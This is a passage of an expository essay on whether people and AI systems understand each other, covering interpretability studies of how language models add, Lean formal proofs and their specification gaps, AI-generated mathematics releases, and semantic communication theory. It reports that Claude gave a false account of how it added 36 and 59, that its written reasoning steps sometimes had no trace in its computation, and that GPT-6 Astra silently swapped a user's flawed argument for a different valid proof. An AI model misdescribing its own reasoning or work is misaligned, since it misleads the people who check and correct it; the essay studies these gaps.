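Two papers from 2026 support the circular arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* calls it a robust regularity across many studies. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, networks did modular sums in several invented languages, and in each language five repeating patterns were enough to preserve the solution and also necessary for it. Both the clock and the pizza methods start from circles, so neither result shows which one a network uses.

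Whether two systems share a procedure also depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. Someone adding on an abacus moves beads and someone adding on paper writes digits, but both carry, so at that level they use the same method. McCracken's claim about networks applies at that level too.

### Numbers inside language models

Language models learn about numbers from human text, and they have to do ordinary addition rather than addition modulo 113. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent right.

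All three represented numbers on something like a helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while others move around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 36 and 46 are in the same place because they have the same last digit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by replacing part of a calculation. For example, they might save the internal state for 36 from the sum 36 + 59, describe it as a point on the helix using only nine quantities, and substitute that description for the first number in a different sum. If the helix contains what the model needs, the score for 95 should rise. In tests like this, the score rose by up to 7.2 points on average, compared with 8.3 when they substituted the original state.

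Kantamneni and Tegmark think the models add by a form of the clock method, in which later layers turn the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum. They could not isolate the step that does this, and they say the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix also did worse on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a general-purpose summary of the same size captured more of what the model used.

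*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the circles that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 in models from different families. But *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found these periods in much simpler systems, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text, probably because people use base ten and favour round numbers. A model trained on Babylonian tablets, which use base 60, might well have a circle that repeats every 60.

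A network can have the right periods without being able to use them. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an older kind of network, an LSTM, on the same text. The pattern that repeats every 10 was stronger in the LSTM, but a simple test for reading a number's last digit from the network's representations did no better than chance on the LSTM and did well on the transformer. Fu and colleagues count Nanda among the researchers who inferred too much from such patterns, though Nanda's conclusion was also based on what happened when the circles were removed.

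Language models also represent the months of the year in a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition rather than by going round this circle. August is the eighth month, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the model's internal state from the month question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. When they moved the state for 6 + 8 into a month question, it tended to answer February.

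Many people would work out the month in the same way, so this model's method is closer to human arithmetic than the 113-number network's. The model represented the months as a circle but did not use the circle to add, so a model's representation alone does not show what procedure it uses.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A more detailed study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It was published by Anthropic, which develops Claude, and used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The method builds a second model that imitates parts of the first but is easier to interpret. This second model has 30 million features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced which features affected which others, then checked some of these links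 by strengthening or weakening features in Claude itself.

They found two main paths, which run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as something near 36 plus something near 60, and gets a sum near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. It combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9, and gets a sum ending in 5.

Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, which is the correct answer.

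Claude's feature for 6 + 9 also turned up in unexpected places, which showed that Claude had learned something more general than a list of answers to sums. For example, the feature was active when Claude had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

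The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of the method Claude had described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

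Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures a small part of what happens. It also doesn't explain what determines where the model's attention goes. They may have missed some carrying, but the two paths they found are enough to explain the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and much more capable models have replaced them. Fu also tested larger and newer models, with up to 671 billion weights, and could still read last digits from their representations almost perfectly. This is evidence about how newer models represent numbers, but it doesn't establish how they add them.

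### How people add

People also have both exact methods and a rough sense of quantity, which the Mundurukú used to compare clouds of dots. Schoolchildren learn to add in writing one column at a time, from right to left, carrying a digit to the next column when a sum exceeds nine. Claude's estimate of the answer's size resembles the rough sense, and its last-digit path resembles the first column of the written method. Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude, like many people, has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers.

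The parts fit together differently. In the written method, the carried 1 connects the columns, while Claude uses the estimate to choose between 85, 95 and 105. A person might do something similar when checking a bill, by noticing that the total should be a bit over 90 and end in 5. Claude's estimate also came from text, whereas the Mundurukú's sense of quantity developed without written numbers.

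People also misdescribe how they reach their conclusions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but did not mention its position when asked why. People who have just added two numbers on paper can describe their method more accurately, because they can look at the steps they wrote down.

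A language model can write out its steps too, and each written digit then becomes part of the input for the next step. But Anthropic found that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal features matched the steps it wrote. For the cosine of a large number, its written steps included a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it in the model.

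### What communication needs

A schoolchild and Claude can agree that 36 + 59 is 95 while using different procedures, and perhaps only the child will describe hers correctly. Agreeing on an answer, using the same procedure and describing one's own procedure correctly are three different things, and communication does not always require all three.

Agreeing on answers is often enough. A customer can pay a bill without knowing how the shopkeeper added it up, and a reader of the Arecibo message can factor its length by any method. But the answers also have to agree on new problems, and there are infinitely many addition problems.

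Knowing how another mind calculates makes it easier to predict where its answers will stop matching ours. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 92 per cent of questions like "what day is three days after Friday?", for intervals of up to a week. Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do the same sums written as modular arithmetic, which would surprise anyone who assumed that it was adding modulo seven.

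Mistakes can also reveal the procedure behind an answer, though not reliably. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a study of ten-digit sums in which language models' answers tended to be off by one because noise disturbed an internal signal for carrying. A child who forgets to carry also gets a digit wrong by one, so a teacher who saw only the answers might mistake one cause for the other.

A correct description of the procedure matters most when one party wants to learn from the other or correct it. If Claude had answered 85 and said it forgot to carry, a teacher who believed this would be correcting a step that Claude probably never took. A false description may do no harm when someone only wants to know whether the answer is right. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone who knows the written method can check each column without knowing how Claude got the answer.

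## Whether formal proof lets people and AI systems understand each other

Formal proof extends this kind of checking from sums to the rest of mathematics, so a person can tell whether an AI system's proof is valid without knowing how the system found it.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. Many mathematicians and AI companies use one called Lean. An author gives Lean some definitions, a formal statement and a proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step.

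Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation that gives the next number. It defines addition by two rules:

- *a* + 0 = *a*
- *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1

Suppose someone wants to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Neither rule says so directly, because the only rule about adding zero has the zero on the right. The proof goes like this:

1. If *n* is 0, then 0 + 0 = 0 by the rule about adding zero.
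2. Suppose that 0 + *k* = *k* for some number *k*. By the other rule, 0 + (*k* + 1) = (0 + *k*) + 1, which is *k* + 1. So if the statement is true for one number, it is true for the next.

Lean's rule of induction then gives the result for every natural number. If the author leaves out the case of 0, the kernel rejects the proof.

Longer proofs usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as *FaithformBench* (2026) explains. Careful readers therefore use Lean to check which assumptions a finished theorem depends on. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, includes such an audit for a theorem about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The audit found no "sorry" and only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which lets an author choose an element from any collection that isn't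 empty.

Once a proof checker accepts a proof, a person and an AI system share the axioms, the rules and the literal statement of the theorem. Either can repeat the check without trusting the other, which is why computer scientists have studied checking answers as a way to learn a language. Lean's definitions also settle questions that ordinary usage may leave open. For example, Mathlib's definition of a prime excludes 1, so it is clear whether a Lean theorem about primes covers 1.

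People and AI systems may still not agree about what the author meant a formally proved statement to say, or know why it is true. The Reservoir page includes a warning that its theorem is weaker than another version of the result, although it refutes a conjecture exactly as the mathematician Paul Erdős stated it in 1946. The kernel cannot give such a warning because it has no information about which version anyone wanted.

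### When the formal statement says something else

A specification gap is a difference between what a formal statement means and what its author intended. Even subtraction can cause one. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, but every operation in Lean has to return a value, so 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a shop's software never sells more apples than the shop has. Using natural numbers, she writes that the stock minus the number sold is never less than 0. Lean accepts a proof immediately, because no natural number is less than 0. The theorem would still hold if the shop had two apples and sold three. To say what she meant, she could write that the number sold is at most the stock. She could also use integers, for which 2 − 3 is −1, and then the proof would fail unless the software prevented such sales.

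Mathlib has similar default values elsewhere.

| Expression | Usual mathematics | Lean with Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, for natural numbers | No natural number is the answer | 0 |
| The smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers | Does not exist | 0 |
| The inverse of a matrix that has no inverse | Does not exist | The zero matrix |

These defaults are convenient for people who know about them, but they can mislead an AI system translating from English. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes a translated statement about groups of matrices that left out the requirement that every matrix in the group have an inverse. Because of the default value, a set containing only the zero matrix met all the conditions in the Lean version.

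*Beyond Compilation* tested AI systems on 227 statements. The best system produced Lean code that compiled, meaning Lean accepted it as well formed, for about 87 per cent of them. Only about 58 per cent passed the test for a faithful translation. General-purpose language models given only one attempt passed it for 20 to 27 per cent.

One way to look for errors in a formal statement is to translate it back into English. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one language model does this without seeing the original English, and a second model compares the two English versions. This may catch many mistakes, but it relies on the models' understanding of English, which no proof kernel checks.

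A project at Meta shows how badly such checking can fail. In spring 2026 the company claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who examined the results. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the statements, and could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error.

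Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which an equation has no solution in natural numbers, then makes a trivial remark about 1/(*n* + 1). The remark makes sense only if such an *n* exists. No such *n* exists for the equation *x* + *y* = *n*, since *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 always solve it. A careless translation would give *n* the default value of 0, allowing Lean to prove the remark anyway. To avoid this in every case, the translator would have to determine which equations have solutions, which no program can always do.

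The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible text, but few textbooks contain definitions like this one, so an AI system could still translate nearly everything mathematicians write. Meta's translations failed because of more ordinary problems, which better systems might overcome.

The size of the specification gap depends more on the statement than on the proof. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read all of that, but the theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a student could check that the Lean statement expresses it correctly. Other famous problems need many more definitions. In November 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib did not yet define either of the two quantities that the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture equates.

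### What an AI system proved about Erdős problem 124

Buzzard was writing in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion among Lean users started by Anh Nguyễn. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had just produced a Lean proof for one of the hundreds of problems Erdős left behind. Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone went "crazy".

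The problem starts with a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. If you subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals of the results, the total has to be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of entries from a list of all the powers of these numbers, using each entry at most once.

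In the easier version, the list includes the zeroth power of each number, which is 1, so it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. Brown's criterion, a known result, then answers the question. Under this criterion, every whole number is such a sum if the list starts with 1 and no entry exceeds the total of all earlier entries by more than 1. For example, 16 meets this condition because the entries before it add up to 26.

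The same argument works for any permitted starting numbers. If *x* is any entry after the first, then for each starting number *d*, the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The reciprocals 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the entries below *x* add up to at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires.

The harder version leaves out 1 and sometimes other small powers. With 3, 4 and 7, the list might begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. No combination of these makes 15, so Brown's criterion fails, and showing that the gaps eventually stop requires a different argument.

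Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed. But it was the easier of two versions, and Erdős had published it in two obscure collections in 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper he wrote with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder problem in mind in 1997 and misstated it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis.

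Aristotle did solve an easier, literal version of the problem, but the Lean statement accurately matched a question that Erdős had printed. His wording probably didn't express what he intended, and nobody could have discovered this by comparing the Lean code with the printed question. Bloom could recognise it because he knew the earlier paper. Aristotle's proof also helped, since Tao said that nobody had noticed how easily the printed version followed from a known result until Boris Alexeev of Harmonic ran the system on it.

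### One theorem with two proofs

AI systems soon went far beyond this problem. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems, all with Lean proofs. The company wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that a model had generated the arguments but that OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI said its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had solved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems.

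OpenAI's most famous claim that month concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said that another model, which it has not released, had proved that a solution can break down in a finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the proof took about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

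Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof differs from the Lean version. In one place, the written proof states a bound on a function that needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers say the Lean check cannot show that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have produced two different proofs.

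A formal proof can be valid without matching the argument it was meant to formalise. In a school-level example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in which both factors are at least 0 when *x* ≥ −1. When they asked for a Lean version of their argument, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors instead.

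Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might keep believing the wrong factorisation. The user and the AI system would then agree about the theorem but disagree about why it is true, much as Claude gave the right answer to 36 + 59 but a false account of how it got there. Lean's check guards against false theorems but not against this kind of misunderstanding.

### What mathematicians made of 722 manuscripts

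On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it had expanded this kind of test because existing ones had become too easy. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs.

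Some of the claimed results would be major if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in computer science, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the article, mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and major results usually need months or years of review.

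Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, and it revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that outside experts detected the error. Lean's kernel is good at catching such mistakes. But an AI system writing a Lean version might have repaired the mistake there and left the manuscript unchanged, as the factorisation example shows.

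Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worried about the majority that had no Lean proofs. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This was one expert's quick judgement of a small part of the release, but it shows that much sorting remains even when a computer can check some of the proofs.

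Readers also had trouble following the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage". Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard University called the papers' publication the start of "a new era".

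OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published two but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

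For some purposes, people need only know that a statement is true. An engineer can rely on a theorem about an algorithm without reading its proof. One of OpenAI's October results is a claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the refutation is correct, researchers have a reason to look for faster algorithms even before they understand the proof. Bastounis and colleagues, despite their criticism, agree that it would be useful to learn from a Lean proof alone whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

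The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that such answers are not what mathematicians mainly want. He wrote the essay in 1993, in reply to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn about speculation and rigour. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending his own work against Jaffe and Quinn, who had criticised him for never fully publishing a major proof. That dispute makes his examples less impartial, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

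Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand and think about mathematics. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof came mostly from people's desire to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

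He also showed how much understanding a formal definition can leave out. A mathematician may think of a derivative as the slope of a curve, as a speed, or as the best straight-line approximation near a point. These ideas lead to the same formal definition, but each can suggest different questions. Two parties can prove the same theorems from Lean's definition even if one of them doesn't know that derivatives have anything to do with speed.

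Thurston's career provides better evidence than his definitions. As a young man, he quickly proved dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field, though he thought it still had plenty of interesting questions. He blamed this partly on his papers, which relied on background that few readers had, and partly on having left others less credit to win. If a human's valid proofs could have this effect, hundreds from an AI system might too. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo already found OpenAI's list of summaries overwhelming.

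Later, Thurston tried to explain a major proof to people from several fields. Some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse. Everyone knew what a proof was, but they did not share the same background.

In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was exceptionally able and should be careful about generalising from his own experience. He might get a satisfactory understanding through informal channels, but less gifted mathematicians may need rigorous proofs to know which ideas they can trust. This is a reasonable point, and it matters even more when an AI system produces an argument that no reader has the background to judge. But although it shows that rigour helps people understand, it doesn't show that rigour is enough. Thurston wanted careful proofs too, and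 thought formalising mathematics by computer was very worthwhile. His remark that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" described the early 1990s and is now out of date.

Many leading mathematicians still agree with his main point. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists initiated a declaration that describes solving problems as only a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted by Bastounis and colleagues).

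### Explaining proofs in natural language

People and language models already share natural languages such as English, which can express more than theorems. People mostly talk to the models in these languages, and mathematics can be communicated in them too. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model wrote its proofs in natural language without formal tools, and that former medallists graded them.

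In natural language, a person can ask what a definition is for, why a proof needs some condition, or whether the question as stated is the interesting one. Lean can't answer these questions. The models' training on human writing may also make some of their ideas easier to follow. Scientific American reports that experts traced the key step of one result by Astra to papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

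A fluent explanation may still be wrong. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) jokes that mathematicians also prove things by citation and authority, and that language models have learned these methods too well. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Explanations of how a model found a proof are even harder to check. With its October release, OpenAI published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups of results.

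Formal proof and natural language can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, produced a Lean proof for another Erdős problem, #728. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős problem #728*, translated it into ordinary mathematical writing so that more people could read it. Tao observed that the result was not the best possible, and the paper identifies the step in the proof that limits it and explains how far the result could be extended. The written version made it easier to see how to improve a theorem that the Lean proof had already shown to be true.

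A person can also use Lean to test an AI system's explanation. If the explanation is that the proof for problem 124 depends on having 1 in the list, the person can remove 1 and see which step fails. If a step fails for the reason given, that is some evidence that the explanation is right, but it doesn't show that the harder version is false, since another proof might work without the 1.

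## Whether two parties can communicate without any shared language

A person who uses Lean to test an AI system's explanation already shares a formal language with it, and usually English too. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine asked how much someone could work out about a language just by watching its speakers, without sharing any language with them.

### Quine's field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one, a scenario Davidson later borrowed. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", then tests the guess by saying "Gavagai?" in other situations and seeing whether the speaker agrees. To do this, the linguist must also guess which responses mean yes and no.

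Suppose the speaker agrees to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view and never otherwise. The word could still mean "attached part of a rabbit", because whenever a rabbit is in view, so is part of one. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it. The linguist could point at an ear and then at a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But if the phrase the linguist takes for "is the same as" means "belongs with", the speaker will say yes either way. A mistake in one translation can hide a mistake in another, just as two different readings of POF and RIK fitted all of Freudenthal's sums.

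According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concluded from such cases that there are always alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world makes one of them the right one. The rabbit example more directly supports a weaker conclusion, that behaviour may not reveal which translation is right. Either way, both translations work equally well for a linguist who only wants help catching rabbits.

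The philosophers Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, apply this argument to extraterrestrials. They accept that people can learn an unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers in a context that shows how they use it. An interstellar message has no such context, and replies take too long. They conclude that exchanging signals alone cannot produce meaningful communication. They also worry that fear might drive two civilisations that cannot communicate to destroy each other.

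Their conclusion is plausible for words like "Ben" and "Mal" in Lincos, but too strong for its lessons about time, where the message includes both a dash and the number that gives its duration. There is also a mathematical theory of what two parties can achieve by exchanging signals alone.

### Users, servers and goals

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob. They considered it unreasonable to require Bob to translate her messages exactly as a bilingual person would. If he swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on for every related pair, he and Alice might have a sensible conversation without noticing. Juba and Sudan therefore defined success as Bob getting what he wants from the conversation.

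Their theory, in the terms they later adopted, uses four ideas:

- The user is the party that wants to achieve something.
- The server is the party whose help the user needs.
- A server is helpful if some user could achieve the goal with it in a reasonable time, whatever messages it has already received.
- A goal is verifiable if the user can check whether it has achieved the goal without trusting the server.

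A server is helpful if some possible user could work with it, even if the server is unfriendly or doesn't know the actual user's language. The condition about earlier messages excludes servers that stop answering permanently after one mistake. It also excludes a server that secretly tosses a coin before each yes-or-no answer and reverses the answer if the coin lands heads. Only someone who knew the results of the tosses could learn anything from its answers.

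### Trying every translator

In this theory, a translator is a program that turns the user's questions into messages and the server's replies into answers. The user does not know which translator is right, but it can list all possible programs, starting with the shortest, and try them one by one.

Some programs never finish, so the user has to limit how long each one runs. In one version that Juba and Sudan describe, the user runs the first program for one step, then the first for two steps and the second for one, then the first for three, the second for two and the third for one, and so on. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. If the right translator is number 1,000 on the list and needs 500 steps, the user reaches it in round 1,499, after about 560 million steps in total.

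The user accepts an answer only if it passes a check. Suppose the user wants to factor 8051, and the server always replies with the largest prime factor of the number it receives. The server reads and writes numbers backwards, but the user does not know this. The table shows what happens with four simple translators.

| Translator | User sends | Server reads | Server sends | User reads | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
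| Change nothing | 8051 | 1508 | 92 | 92 | 8051 ÷ 92 leaves 47 |
| Reverse replies | 8051 | 1508 | 92 | 29 | 8051 ÷ 29 leaves 18 |
| Reverse questions | 1508 | 8051 | 79 | 79 | 8051 ÷ 79 leaves 72 |
| Reverse both | 1508 | 8051 | 79 | 97 | 97 × 83 = 8051 |

The user can check the last answer by multiplying, whatever language the server uses. The check also guards against lies, but it does not show that the server understood the question, because a server that always replied 79 would lead the user to the same correct answer.

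The user can factor a number as small as 8051 without a server by trying every divisor up to 89, and one of the programs on its list does this while ignoring the server. To be sure of gaining something from the conversation, the user has to bring a problem it could not have solved alone. Factoring a number with a thousand digits is probably such a problem, since nobody knows a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer.

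### Answers that are hard to check

A user can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, but many correct answers have no such simple check. In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Suppose a server claims that the first player can force a win from some position on an enormous board. A complete winning strategy must include a reply to every move the opponent could make, so it may be far too long for the user to read.

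Hex belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially (for example, as the square or cube) with the length of the problem. A user with little time can still check the answers through an interactive proof, in which the user asks the server random questions that are very likely to expose a false claim.

One method, by Carsten Lund and colleagues, checks the total of a long list of values. Take the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 3*xy* + *x* + 1, where *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 2 and 5, so the total is 9. Suppose the server claims it is 10.

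1. The user asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The correct answer is 5*x* + 2, which gives 2 when *x* is 0 and 7 when *x* is 1. Those add up to 9, so a server that wants to defend its claim has to send a different formula, such as 6*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 8.
2. The user picks a random number, say 7, and puts it into the server's formula. The result is 44.
3. The user works out *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1), which is 8 + 29 = 37. The server's formula was wrong.

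The lines 5*x* + 2 and 6*x* + 2 meet at only one point, so the user would catch this false formula 99 times out of 100 by testing it at a random whole number from 0 to 99. The user could have added the four values directly when there were only two variables, but 50 variables give more than a quadrillion values. By removing one variable per round, the user can still finish in about 50 rounds. Adi Shamir showed that a method of this kind works for every problem in PSPACE.

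Juba and Sudan combined interactive proofs with the search for a translator. Their theorem concerns PSPACE-complete problems, such as Hex. A fast program can convert every other PSPACE problem into any one of these. For each PSPACE-complete problem, a single user can get the right answer from every helpful server, in time that grows polynomially with the problem's length. If the server is unhelpful or deceptive, the user may take much longer, but its chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most one in three, and repeating the checks makes this chance tiny.

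Since the problem is PSPACE-complete, the user can turn each question in the proof into the kind of question the server already answers, so the server does not need to know anything about interactive proofs. If the translator is wrong, the replies fail the checks and the user moves on to the next translator.

Juba and Sudan also proved that, without a shared language, no user can get help from every helpful server on problems outside PSPACE. The proof assumes that if a server might use some language, it might also use any quick re-encoding of that language. Every user will then be misled by some server that would help somebody else. They suggest that detecting computer viruses may be a problem of this kind. A user that understands its server perfectly but does not trust it faces the same limit, because both users can rely only on what they can check.

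### From computation to other goals

Few conversations are about problems in PSPACE, but Juba and Sudan (2008) extended the theory to many kinds of goals in *Universal Semantic Communication II*. They concluded that a user can achieve a goal with every helpful server if and only if the user can verify some suitable related goal.

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, give the example of a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer. If the computer can detect what the printer produces, it can try one format after another until the page is right. They also allow for goals that never end, such as printing every page correctly from now on, and count a user as successful if it makes only a finite number of mistakes. They compare their approach to Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls "slab!" to an assistant, where the call succeeds if the assistant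 brings a slab.

Goldreich and colleagues call the ability to check progress "sensing". Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* explains the two conditions sensing must meet with an example of robots that move goods around a warehouse. A sensor must be safe, meaning that it reports success only when the goods have arrived. It must also be viable, meaning that the user has some way to get it to report success. For example, if a shelf blocks the camera, the user can move the shelf or ask another robot to confirm the delivery. Both conditions are needed, because a sensor that never reports success would still be safe, and one that always does would still be viable.

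### The cost of having no language

The search for a translator can take an extremely long time. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest translator that works. Goldreich and colleagues do not recommend using their procedures in practice.

A user who shares no language with a server cannot always find a way to communicate quickly, even with a clever search. Juba and Sudan considered servers that ignore every message unless it begins with a secret password. If the password is 50 bits long and the user can try a million a second, finding it may take almost 36 years. They proved that no user can keep this time from growing exponentially with password length for all such servers, assuming that fast programs cannot solve every PSPACE problem, even using random choices. Most computer scientists believe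 this assumption is true.

Juba and Sudan (2010), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, reduced the overhead by accounting for what each side expects of the other. The server's designer expects some kinds of user more than others, and the user has its own guesses about which kinds a typical server can help. They measure how well these expectations agree by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each kind of user and adding up the results.

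| Way of communicating | User's guess | Server designer's expectation | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 10% |

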